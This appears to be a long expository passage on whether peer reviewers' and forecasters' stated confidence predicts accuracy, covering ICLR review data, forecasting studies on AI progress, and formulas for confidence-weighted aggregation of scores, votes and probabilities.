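The best evidence on this comes from *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026), which analysed 53,732 ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2022. Huang used a model to estimate each paper's quality from its scores, and found that confident reviewers score below the level this quality would predict. The coefficient is between about −0.14 and −0.22, on a scale where random variation between reviewers has a standard deviation of 1. Confident reviewers therefore seem to be harsher than other reviewers of the same paper. If so, the choice of papers can't fully explain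 their lower scores.

The model assumes that a paper's quality is unrelated to its reviewers' confidence. If weak papers tend to get confident reviewers, the coefficient will partly reflect differences between papers. Comparing each reviewer only with the others on the same paper would avoid this.

Huang's result also doesn't show whether confident reviewers are harsher on the same paper because experts see more flaws or because easy rejections feel certain. The second explanation seems simpler, since it accounts for both the extreme scores and the low scores. But both could be true, and some reviewers may also be harsh and confident whatever they read. ICLR's public data don't identify reviewers across papers, so outsiders can't check whether the same people keep giving low scores with high confidence.

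A conference could separate these explanations with little extra work by asking reviewers how well they know the topic when they have seen only the title and abstract, as the RATE project did, so that their verdict on the paper can't influence their answer. If reviewers who claim expertise at that stage still score the same papers lower than other reviewers do, easy rejections don't explain the difference.

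### Who reports high confidence

At NIPS 2016, as NeurIPS was then called, junior reviewers reported less confidence than senior ones. Junior reviewers may have known less, or senior reviewers may be more used to sounding sure, and the confidence ratings alone don't show which.

*Confident, but Undervalued* (Samahita and Zanella, 2025) shows how much a confidence grade can depend on who gives it and who will read it. It covers 853 papers submitted to the Irish Economic Association's annual conference between 2017 and 2023. Each paper had one referee, who gave it an acceptance score from 1 to 5 and then rated their own confidence "within the knowledge area". The bottom grade was for people not qualified to judge the paper and the top grade was for experts in the field, so the scale is closer to self-rated expertise than to certainty about a verdict. Referees chose the top grade for 27% of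 papers, compared with 10% at ICLR, where the top grade requires absolute certainty and careful checking of the details.

Women reported more confidence than men, averaging 3.99 compared with 3.75. Adjusting for the paper's characteristics and the referee's career reduced the gap to 0.18. This gap came mainly from full professors and from papers outside the referee's own field. Men reported higher confidence on papers in their own field, as one would expect, but women didn't. Women reported higher confidence when they worked at a different institution from the organisers.

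Samahita and Zanella suggest that women overstate their confidence because they expect organisers to doubt their expertise. The pattern fits this explanation, but the study didn't test what the referees knew, so it can't show that anyone overstated their confidence. The women may have known more about neighbouring fields, or the men may have understated their own knowledge of those fields.

The organisers seemed to treat the same grade differently depending on the referee's gender. When a referee rated a paper "probably accept" with the highest confidence, organisers were 34 percentage points less likely to accept it if the referee was a woman. When a referee gave the same grade with a confidence of 3 or below, they were 17 points more likely to accept it if the referee was a woman. These estimates come from small groups of papers and are imprecise, but claiming high confidence seems to have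 helped women less than men.

After adjustment, organisers were also about 27 percentage points less likely to accept a paper the referee scored as borderline if the referee was a woman. Samahita and Zanella interpret this as women having less influence, reasoning that organisers who fully trusted an undecided referee would accept half of such papers. This interpretation seems debatable, because a borderline score doesn't give the organisers a recommendation to follow or ignore.

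Unlike most work on confidence in peer review, this study also has an outcome from outside the review process: how often each paper was later cited. Women's scores tracked citations more closely than men's, especially after several years. Samahita and Zanella call this only suggestive, and part of the difference could arise because accepted papers get more exposure. They compare referees by gender, not confidence, but their data include a score, a confidence grade and a citation count for each paper, so they could also check whether confident referees' scores predict citations better.

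Citations would still be a rough standard. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, followed up about 400 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2014 and 680 rejected ones that appeared elsewhere. They concluded that reviewers' quality scores predicted citations poorly among high-scoring papers. If the scores barely predict citations in that range, finding that confidence doesn't improve the prediction wouldn't tell us much about confidence.

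### The missing test

A brief search found no study that compares reviewers' confidence with errors planted in a paper, errors found later, or replication results. The evidence in this section shows that confident reviewers agree more, give lower scores and write more negatively, but not that they are right more often.

Researchers have run this kind of test without asking reviewers how confident they were. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), reviewers in controlled trials found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that experimenters had inserted into a manuscript, and training helped little. Since reviewers miss so many, their confidence could help identify who catches more. Reviewers who report a 5 might find more errors than the others, or they might miss just as many and be surer that nothing is wrong.

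The test could start from existing materials. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 published psychology papers and gave the papers to AI systems. The best system caught 71 of the errors. The papers and errors are public, so an organiser could give the same papers to human reviewers along with a confidence question.

The organiser would also need to hand out clean copies of the papers, without planted errors. Confident reviewers write longer and harsher reviews, and a reviewer who complains about many things will find some planted errors by luck. Clean copies would show how often each group reports errors that aren't there, which Litvak did not measure for the AI systems. The form should ask how likely the paper is to contain a serious error, because a general confidence grade wouldn't distinguish a reviewer who is sure the paper is sound from one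 who is sure it has a serious error.

The study would have to be fairly large. Suppose less confident reviewers catch 25% of planted errors and confident ones catch 33%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the organiser would need about 500 reviews from each group, with one planted error in each paper. ICLR 2027 had received 125,048 reviews by early November 2026, so a thousand more would be a small addition. It would be harder to find authors willing to have errors planted in their papers, and reviewers willing to spend hours on those papers.

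## Checking confidence against known answers in forecasting

Conference reviewers rarely find out whether they were right, but answers to quiz questions and predictions of elections and benchmark scores can be checked. Researchers have used all of these to test whether more confident people are right more often. The result depends heavily on the question, and a theory from psychology helps to explain why.

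### Why confidence follows popularity

According to the psychologist Asher Koriat's self-consistency account, people answer a question with two options by thinking of a few relevant cues and choosing the option that most of them support. The more the cues agree, the more confident people feel. People with similar backgrounds draw their cues from much the same pool. If most of that pool supports one answer, most people will choose it and feel more confident than those who choose the other.

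Koriat and Yehudai (2026) report in *Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments* that confidence rises with the popularity of an answer across a wide range of subjects. Confident people are right more often on questions that most people answer correctly, but less often on questions that most people get wrong.

Suppose people are asked whether Addis Ababa is in Ethiopia or Egypt, and whether Reno, Nevada, is east or west of Los Angeles. People often say Reno is farther east because most of Nevada is east of most of California, but it is about 86 miles farther west. Suppose also that for each question, 70% of the cues in the pool support the popular answer (Ethiopia and east), and that each person thinks of five cues at random.

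| Cues supporting the person's answer | Share of people | Right about Addis Ababa | Right about Reno |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 44% | 70% | 30% |
| 4 of 5 | 39% | 93% | 7% |
| 5 of 5 | 17% | 99% | 1% |

Someone whose cues all agree is almost certainly right about Addis Ababa and almost certainly wrong about Reno. They feel equally sure in both cases, so they can't tell from their confidence which kind of question they are facing. Someone who has studied the map doesn't need to guess from cues. That person would be useful to a panel but hard to identify by confidence, because many people who are wrong will sound just as sure.

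Koriat and Yehudai note that people are also more confident in popular choices when the question is about personal preferences or attitudes, which have no right answer. This effect alone could explain why confident ICLR reviewers agree more with each other. Koriat and Yehudai argue that confidence should be tested by whether people would make the same choice again, not by whether the choice is accurate. This may well be a good description of what confidence measures, but a committee needs to know whether the paper is sound.

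### Tests of confidence weighting

If the majority is usually surer as well as larger, counting confident people more will rarely change the result. This is roughly what Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, found. They asked students to predict American football games, online workers to predict races in the 2018 US midterm elections, and mostly basketball fans to predict basketball games. Everyone rated their confidence in each prediction from 1 to 5. Compared with a simple majority vote, multiplying votes by confidence gained 3.5 correct predictions out of 216 in football and 0.5 out of 110 in the elections, and lost 2 out of 465 in basketball. (A tie counts as half.)

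The Reno question illustrates how little confidence weighting can do. If 30% of people answer correctly with an average confidence of 4.5, and 70% answer wrongly with an average of 3.5, the wrong answer still wins by 2.45 to 1.35. Even if everyone in the minority chose 5, the correct answer would win only if the majority's average confidence was below about 2.1.

Steeper weights can change more results, but not necessarily for the better. Hamada, Nakayama and Saiki (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds and collective decision-making in a survival situation*, asked 119 students to imagine they had crashed on the moon. The students ranked 15 salvaged items by survival value and rated their confidence in each rank from 1 to 5. The researchers then combined the rankings within 25 groups of four or five and compared the combined rankings with one by NASA staff.

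| | Average error |
|---|---|
| Individual students | 47.0 |
| Confidence-weighted ranking | 41.1 |
| Unweighted ranking | 40.0 |
| Ranking agreed in discussion | 36.9 |

The difference between the weighted and unweighted rankings was not statistically significant, but it gave no support for weighting. The weights were so steep that if three people reported confidence of 1, 3 and 5, the third would get 87% of the weight. In a small group, this comes close to letting one person decide, which loses most of the benefit of averaging.

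In a simulation using the same students' answers, confidence weighting did help larger groups, probably because they contain several confident people whose errors can cancel out. The small-group result is more relevant to conferences.

The link between confidence and error also varied from item to item and averaged close to zero. The estimated variation implies that on about six of the 15 items, the more confident students were further from NASA's ranking. This fits Koriat's account, although the study didn't test whether these were the items that most students got wrong.

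### Whether confidence identifies the better judges

A chair might instead use confidence to select only the people who say they know the subject. In the election study, 32 of the 309 participants called themselves "extremely knowledgeable" about politics. Their majority vote predicted 85 races correctly, compared with 87 for the full sample, and weighting their votes by confidence lowered the total to 84.

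Individually, self-described experts were right 68.2% of the time, compared with 60.8% for all participants and 67.0% for the people with the highest scores on a political knowledge quiz. Yet their combined forecasts were no better than the full sample's, probably because there were too few experts to average. Each participant predicted 25 of the 110 races, so each race had only about seven self-described experts, compared with about 70 people in the full sample.

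Shirasuna and Honda (2023), in *Can individual subjective confidence in training questions predict group performance*, tested whether confidence on one question predicts accuracy on another. About 150 people answered 70 questions about which of two cities has the larger population, and about 150 others answered 25 questions about which country a city is in. Confidence predicted accuracy on the same question for 43% of the population questions and 64% of the country questions. It predicted accuracy on a different question for only 13% of the possible pairs of population questions and 20% of the pairs of country questions. On average, 40 extra points of confidence on a 100-point scale roughly doubled the odds of being right about the same question.

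The researchers also simulated groups of the most confident people. These groups did best under almost all conditions, but those chosen by their confidence on a single question tended to do worse on new questions than on the original one. Choosing people by their average confidence on five questions worked better. Confident people also gave more similar answers, so a confident group has less variety to cancel out its errors. On the country questions, two people from the most confident group agreed 57.3% of the time, compared with 52.5% for two people from a mixed group.

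For a conference, this suggests asking reviewers how confident they are about each paper separately. A reviewer who was sure about one paper on language models may have happened to know its topic and could be guessing about the next.

Colleagues' opinions of an expert don't seem to be a good substitute for testing the expert on questions with known answers. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on sets of questions. The experts ranked each other consistently, but their rankings were a poor guide to actual performance.

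### The surprisingly popular method

Confidence can't show when the majority is wrong, so in 2017 Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed also asking people what percentage of others will agree with them. Their method chooses the answer that gets more votes than people expected.

In the Reno example, 30% of people correctly answer "west". Suppose they know that few people know this, and expect 15% of people to say "west". The other 70% think their own answer is obvious and expect 10% to say "west". The average expected share is 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 10 = 11.5%. The actual share is 30%, so "west" is surprisingly popular and the method selects it, even though most people chose the other answer.

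The method works well on factual questions such as state capitals, but its record in forecasting is mixed. The table shows the number of correct predictions in the studies by Rutchick and colleagues.

| Group | Contests | Majority vote | Confidence-weighted | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football, all students | 216 | 116.5 | 120 | 111 |
| Football, top fifth on a quiz | 216 | 127.5 | 129 | 130 |
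| Elections, everyone | 110 | 87 | 87.5 | 88 |
| Elections, self-described experts | 110 | 85 | 84 | 79 |
| Elections, top quiz scores | 110 | 87.5 | 88 | 91 |
| Basketball, mostly fans | 465 | 306.5 | 304.5 | 313 |

The method did best in groups that had shown their knowledge on a quiz, but in those groups it made a total of just 12.5 more correct predictions than a majority vote across 791 contests. In an earlier study of football forecasts by self-described experts, it beat confidence weighting but lost to the majority vote. FiveThirtyEight, a website that forecasts from polls and statistics, beat the method every time in the newer studies.

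One likely reason is that nobody knows next Sunday's score. Someone can know where Reno is and know that most people don't, but someone who picks an underdog may only have a hunch. The method will still select the underdog if slightly more people share the hunch than the group expected.

The method would also be awkward to use with only a few reviewers. A lone critic on a panel of four makes up 25% of the votes, so the method would reject the paper whenever the panel's average expected share of rejections was below 25%. This would sometimes prevent a shared mistake, but it would also let an eccentric reviewer veto a paper whenever nobody expected the objection.

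### Forecasts about AI

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests). By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

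| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If we treat these as yes-or-no forecasts, the experts' average probabilities have a Brier score of 0.58 and the superforecasters' 0.82, both far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. This resembles the Reno question, because both groups leaned the wrong way and the surer group was further off. But it is weaker evidence than four independent mistakes would be, because all four results depended on how fast AI improved, and a forecaster who misjudged the speed would probably miss all of them.

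Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. Experts were more optimistic about technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. For example, they expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts may have understood AI better, or may just have expected rapid progress in everything.

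Combining forecasts improved accuracy far more than choosing between the groups did. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which is more than five times the gap between the groups, but it didn't beat a simple extrapolation of past trends.

The institute's newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks experts how uncertain they are as well as what they expect. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, estimate that 49% of the total variation in forecasts comes from experts' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them. If expert $i$'s forecast has mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and $\bar{\mu}$ is the average of the means, we can split the variance of the combined forecast like this:

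$$\text{Total variance} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sigma_i^2 \; + \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\mu_i - \bar{\mu})^2$$

Suppose half the experts expect a benchmark score of 60%, half expect 90%, and each has a standard deviation of 15 points. The variance within each expert's forecast and the variance between the experts' means are then both 225, so the combined standard deviation is about 21 points. Someone who consulted only one expert would get an interval that was too narrow by a factor of 1.4, unless that expert had good reason to be more certain than the rest.

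Neither term includes errors shared by all the experts, and early results suggest they did share one. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert predicted a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on a set of hard programming problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, although a reader pointed out that this meant solving only five of 15 problems.

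There doesn't seem to be an overall accuracy score for the panel yet, and these examples could be unusually bad. Todd, a panel member, graded five of his own forecasts. Three were within his intervals, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. If he used the panel's usual range from the 25th to the 75th percentile, three out of five is about what a well-calibrated forecaster would get. For a stricter test, Carlini (2025) has collected readers' 90% intervals on questions about AI in 2027 and 2030.

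Some groups have predicted AI progress fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored a survey of 421 people, many of them early in AI careers and expecting rapid progress. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too high on a software engineering benchmark (88% compared with 80.9%) and too low on a cybersecurity one (62% compared with 82%). They also expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual total was $30.4 billion. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at a 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers and concluded that, on the broadest summary, they had judged the pace about right.

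### When AI researchers' confidence is informative

Confidence should be most informative when the majority is usually right, the question is familiar, and people have had feedback on similar questions. AI research meets these conditions unevenly.

Nobody can check whether the majority is right about an open question, but a panel's answers to similar past questions give some indication. Performance weighting also relies on such past questions. On AI benchmarks, recent majorities have been too cautious more often than too optimistic. If a panel keeps being too cautious, giving extra weight to its most confident sceptics will make it less accurate.

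Familiarity affects whether people use the same cues. In one experiment that Koriat and Yehudai reanalysed, people learned pairs of words and predicted whether they would remember them. The strength of a person's prediction correlated with the share of other people who made the same prediction at 0.48 for closely associated words, but only 0.04 for unrelated words. In a second experiment, people were somewhat consistent with themselves on unrelated pairs, so they were probably relying on personal cues.

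A paper that compares training methods on a standard benchmark is more like the associated words, because reviewers share a list of things to check. A paper on a new way to detect deception in language models may be more like the unrelated words, and two reviewers who both report a confidence of 4 on it could have entirely different reasons. Shared cues can still mislead people, though. Koriat and Yehudai also studied people's feeling that they would recognise an answer they couldn't recall. This feeling was most consistent between people on questions that brought a lot of information to mind, whether or not the information was correct. Questions about AI timelines could easily be of this kind, because people in the field discuss them constantly.

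Feedback is best for short-term forecasts. Seasonal contests, for example, score people within months. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) found professionals and AI systems statistically tied in such contests. Members of the expert panel have also been revising their views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that between mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts did.

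Experts may still not have updated their forecasts enough. In the same spring survey, they expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

Conference reviewers get almost no feedback of this kind, even on papers about familiar topics. People assessing catastrophic risks from future AI systems have neither feedback nor familiar cases, and there is no record of whether the majority is usually right. Their accuracy on other questions may not help much in judging their risk estimates either. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with how likely they thought the long-term risks were.

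## Turning confidence into weights

Even if the confident members of a panel are more accurate, the chair has to decide how much more weight to give their judgments. Scores, yes-or-no votes and probabilities each need a different formula, and each formula depends on assumptions that a real panel may not meet.

### Weights for scores

The simplest rule is the plain average of the $n$ ratings:

$$\bar{r} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i$$

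Suppose each rating is the paper's true quality plus an error, and the errors are independent and average zero. If reviewer $i$'s error has variance $\sigma_i^2$, the plain average of $n$ ratings has an error variance of $\sum_i \sigma_i^2 / n^2$. When all the reviewers are equally accurate, no other weighted average has a lower error variance.

When their accuracy differs, a weighted average $\sum_i w_i r_i$, with weights adding up to 1, can do better. Its error variance is $\sum_i w_i^2\sigma_i^2$. Moving a little weight from reviewer $j$ to reviewer $i$ changes this at a rate of $2w_i\sigma_i^2 - 2w_j\sigma_j^2$, so the chair can keep improving the average until $w_i\sigma_i^2$ is the same for everyone. This gives inverse-variance weights, which *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* also derives:

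$$w_i = \frac{1/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_k 1/\sigma_k^2} \qquad\qquad \text{error variance} = \frac{1}{\sum_k 1/\sigma_k^2}$$

For example, if one reviewer's typical error is 1 point and another's is 2, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the weighted average has an error variance of 0.8. The plain average has an error variance of 1.25, which is worse than using the better reviewer alone.

The chair needs to know each $\sigma_i$. In *Calibration with confidence*, MacKay, Kenna and colleagues (2017) propose asking assessors for it directly. Each assessor gives a score and an uncertainty, such as "6, give or take 2", which means they think there is a two-thirds chance that the right score is between 4 and 8. An assessor who answers "6, give or take 1" gets four times as much weight as this one.

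Their method also estimates how harsh each assessor is, by comparing assessors who scored the same items, and removes the effect from the scores. At a conference like ICLR, confident reviewers give lower scores, so weighting by confidence without this correction penalises any paper that happens to get a confident reviewer. But the method assumes that an assessor is equally harsh on everything, and MacKay and colleagues point out that people may be harsher on topics they feel sure about.

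Some funders only ask whether confidence is high, medium or low. MacKay and colleagues convert these answers into weights of $\lambda^2$, 1 and $\lambda^{-2}$, where $\lambda$ is the ratio between the uncertainties at neighbouring levels. They suggest a value of about 2, and used 1.75 in one test as a reasonable guess. A high-confidence score gets 9.4 times the weight of a low-confidence one if $\lambda$ is 1.75, and 16 times if it is 2. The assessors' answers don't show which value is right.

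### Multiplying by a 1 to 5 grade

Another common shortcut is to use the confidence grade $c_i$ itself as the weight:

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i r_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

Using the grades as weights would be the same as inverse-variance weighting if error variance were inversely proportional to grade, so that reviewers at grade 5 had one fifth of the error variance of reviewers at grade 1. Nobody designed the grades to have this property. They are ordered labels, like small, medium and large, and the weights depend on which numbers the form assigns to them.

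Suppose a paper has ratings of 3, 6 and 8 from reviewers with confidence 5, 3 and 2, and the acceptance threshold is 5.2. The plain average is 5.67. Weighting each rating by the reviewer's confidence gives (15 + 18 + 16) / 10 = 4.90, so the chair rejects the paper. If the form had numbered the same five confidence levels from 6 to 10 instead of 1 to 5, the weights would have been 10, 8 and 7. The weighted average would then have been 5.36, and the chair would have accepted the paper.

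*Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (Shaffer and Voicu, 2026) still uses this rule in its model of how often attackers will break into an organisation's computers. The model starts with a survey asking security experts how well each defence works, and multiplies their answers by their self-rated expertise. Shaffer and Voicu concede that this arithmetic is not valid and call it a practical compromise. Earlier in the paper, they criticise a widely used system for scoring software vulnerabilities because it does arithmetic on ordered labels.

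Their model calculates the mean and median with and without the expertise weights, and uses the lowest of the four as its estimate of how well the defence works. This limits the harm from bad weights, because the weights can lower the estimate but never raise it. Neither the lowest nor the highest estimate would be as safe for a conference, which can wrongly reject a paper as well as wrongly accept one.

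### One paper under different rules

The chair could instead base the weights on data. In the first-round ICLR ratings that Arbuzov and colleagues analysed, less confident reviewers were 1.48 times as noisy as confident ones in 2023 and 1.30 times as noisy in 2025. If weight is inversely proportional to noise, the reviewer with confidence 5 counts 1.48 or 1.30 times as much as each of the others. (The reviewers with confidence 3 and 2 both belong to the less confident group.)

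The final scores from ICLR 2023 give a very different answer. If ratings have a variance of $B$ between papers and $W$ among the reviews of one paper, two reviews of the same paper have a correlation of $r = B/(B+W)$. Noise is $W/B$, so:

$$\text{noise} = \frac{1-r}{r}$$

The correlation was 0.24 for pairs of reviewers at confidence 2 and 0.49 for pairs at confidence 5, so their noise was 3.17 and 1.04, respectively. A reviewer at confidence 5 therefore gets about three times the weight of one at confidence 2. If the weight for confidence 3 is anywhere between these two, the paper's score is between 4.59 and 4.99.

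| Rule | Weights for the ratings 3, 6 and 8 | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1, 1, 1 | 5.67 | Accept |
| Confidence grade | 5, 3, 2 | 4.90 | Reject |
| First-round noise, 2023 | 1.48, 1, 1 | 5.30 | Accept |
| First-round noise, 2025 | 1.30, 1, 1 | 5.42 | Accept |
| Final-score noise, 2023 | 3.04, 1 to 3.04, 1 | 4.59 to 4.99 | Reject |

If the other two reviewers have equal weight, the critic needs more than 1.64 times the weight of each to get the paper rejected. The first-round data never produce a ratio that high, although the 2024 ratio of 1.59 came close.

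Part of the disagreement arises because the first-round figures merge the grades into two groups, which hides some of the difference between grades 5 and 2. The correlation of 0.49 is also imprecise, but if the true figure were 0.39, the score would still be between 4.99 and 5.19, just below the line.

The more serious problem is when the ratings were given. Final scores aren't independent opinions, as explained earlier, and the raised ratings on accepted papers make all reviewers look less noisy. If this effect were larger for confident reviewers, it would give them extra weight. First-round ratings are therefore a better source of weights, even though they give a less dramatic result.

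Even the first-round weights depend on an assumption about which papers confident reviewers receive, because these reviewers count as less noisy only if we credit them for the wider range of their ratings across papers.

Suppose confident reviewers received a more varied set of papers, and a rating point means the same thing whoever gives it. Then the weights should depend only on the variance among reviews of the same paper. In 2023 this variance was 2.34 for confident reviewers and 2.02 for the others, so a confident reviewer should get 2.02/2.34 = 0.86 times the weight of a less confident one. Our paper would score 5.79, which is higher than its plain average.

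Now suppose both groups received equally varied papers. Confident reviewers must then spread their ratings about 1.31 times as widely for the same differences in quality (the square root of 0.86/0.50, the ratio of the two groups' variances between papers). The chair should therefore shrink their ratings to the common scale before giving them 1.48 times the weight. The two adjustments nearly cancel, so a point from a confident reviewer counts 1.13 times as much as a point from anyone else, and the paper scores about 5.56.

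So the weights of 1.48 and 1.30 are higher for the confident reviewer than they would be with the shrinking step. The final-score weights also leave out that step, and they are based on the further assumption that reviewers at confidence 2 and confidence 5 received equally varied papers.

### Weights for votes

If reviewers only vote on whether a claim is true, the best weights come from the odds that each reviewer is right. Suppose the claim starts with even odds and reviewer $i$ votes correctly with probability $p_i$, whether or not the claim is true. If a reviewer is right 90% of the time, a "true" vote from them is nine times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false. That vote therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 9, while a "false" vote from the same reviewer divides them by 9.

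If the reviewers' errors are independent, the chair can multiply all these factors together. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. With $v_i = 1$ for a "true" vote and $-1$ for a "false" one:

$$\log(\text{odds that the claim is true}) = \sum_i v_i \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Each reviewer's weight is the logarithm of their odds of being right. The chair adds the weights of reviewers who judge the claim true and subtracts the weights of those who judge it false. If the sum is positive, the claim is more likely true than false. According to *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013), Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that this rule is optimal when reviewers' errors are independent and the chair knows each reviewer's accuracy.

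These weights can let one expert decide every outcome. Abramowitz and Mattei (2022), in *Distributed Weighting of Experts*, give the example of five experts who are right 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90% of the time. Their weights are 0.41, 0.41, 0.41, 0.85 and 2.2, so the best expert outweighs the other four combined. The group is then right 90% of the time, compared with 82% if all five votes count equally. Even when the other four all disagree with the best expert, the best expert is slightly more likely to be right, with odds of 9 to 7.9, or a 53% chance.

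The rule is riskier when the chair overestimates someone. If the best expert is actually right only 70% of the time, so is the group, whereas equal votes would have made it right 75% of the time.

Underestimating every expert's accuracy can be almost harmless. Abramowitz and Mattei consider a chair who judges experts by how often they agree with the chair's own opinion, which is right only 60% of the time. The resulting weights are far too small and too similar, so the other four experts can overrule the best one if they all agree. The group is still right 89.8% of the time, because the decision changes only in that case, where the two sides are nearly even. This suggests that a chair with poor information about accuracy should make the weights more equal than the formula recommends.

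*Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* (Meyen, Sigg and colleagues, 2021) uses the confidence each person reports for each decision as $p_i$. Suppose one person is 76% sure that a suspect is innocent, and two others are each 51% sure that the suspect is guilty. The majority vote is guilty, but the weighted vote is innocent with 75% confidence.

They tested this on 21 students in groups of three. Each student watched a sequence of red and blue disks and judged whether a fair or a biased coin had produced it. The weighted votes matched the best available answer in 76.2% of trials, compared with 66.7% for a simple majority. Groups that discussed their answers also matched it in 76.2% of trials, although they weighted their members somewhat more equally than the formula does.

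The experiment shows that stated confidence can work as a weight when the assumptions hold. Group members saw separate sequences, so their evidence was independent, and earlier research had found that people's confidence is well calibrated on this task. Half the trials were also designed so that the confident person should overrule the other two. Reviewers all read the same paper, so they are more like the radiologists in Meyen and colleagues' example, who study the same X-ray and can all be misled by its poor quality.

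The formula also doesn't limit any reviewer's influence. A reviewer who claims to be 99.9% sure gets a weight of 6.9 and outvotes three reviewers who each claim to be 90% sure. Very few people can tell 99% from 99.9% in their own judgments, so a chair who uses stated confidence this way should cap it.

### Averaging probabilities

When panel members give the probability that a claim is true, their confidence is already part of the answer, since 0.9 is a stronger opinion than 0.6. The chair can average the probabilities themselves (linear pooling) or their log-odds (logarithmic pooling). With weights $w_i$ that add up to 1:

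$$p_{\text{lin}} = \sum_i w_i p_i \qquad\qquad \log\frac{p_{\log}}{1-p_{\log}} = \sum_i w_i \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

If three people give probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the linear average is 0.60. The corresponding log-odds are 2.20, 0.41 and −0.85. Their average is 0.585, which corresponds to a probability of 0.64. This is higher than the linear average because 0.9 is much further from even odds than 0.3 is on the log-odds scale.

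The choice matters much more for very small probabilities. If one person says 1% and another says 0.01%, the linear average is about 0.5% and the log-odds average is about 0.1%. If anyone says exactly zero, the log-odds average is zero whatever the others say.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) proves that the Brier score of a linear average is never worse than the average Brier score of the individual forecasts. In our example, if the claim is true, the three people score 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, an average of 0.22, while their average forecast of 0.60 scores 0.16. The same argument doesn't work for log-odds averaging. When the project ran an AI forecaster five times on each question, log-odds averaging did not consistently do better than linear averaging.

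Log-odds averaging handles uninformative answers better than linear averaging. If four forecasts are 95% and the fifth is 50% because that run failed, the fifth lowers the linear average by nine percentage points and the log-odds average by about four. A panel member who writes "50%" because they have no idea has the same effect.

The weights $w_i$ shouldn't reward confidence a second time, but they can correct exaggeration. According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), if a source multiplies its true log-odds by $k$, the exact correction is a weight of $1/k$. The bold forecaster in the first section said 90% for claims that turned out true 70% of the time, which exaggerates the log-odds by a factor of 2.6. A weight of 0.39 turns the 90% back into 70%. This weight has to come from a record of outcomes, not from the person's own confidence.

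### Extremizing and shared information

If several people independently find evidence for a claim, the combined evidence should make us more confident than any one of them. Forecasters allow for this by extremizing, which means moving the average away from 50%. They usually multiply the average log-odds by a factor $\gamma$ greater than 1. The right size of $\gamma$ depends on how much information the people share.

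*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Two experts each see one earlier flip land heads, so each gives a probability of 2/3 that the next flip will be heads. The right combined answer is 3/4 if they saw different flips, but still 2/3 if they saw the same one. The experts give the same answers in both cases, so no formula that uses only those answers can be right in both.

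Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, derives the factor for $N$ well-calibrated, equally good experts. If the claim started with even odds and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two experts' log-odds, given the true answer, then:

$$\gamma = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

| Correlation | Factor for three experts | Result for 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
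| 0 | 3 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.64 |

The factor can't exceed $1/\rho$ however many experts join. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred experts justify a factor of only 1.98. Overconfidence lowers the factor further. If three experts with a correlation of 0.5 all exaggerate as much as the bold forecaster, the factor is 0.58, so the chair should move the average towards 50%.

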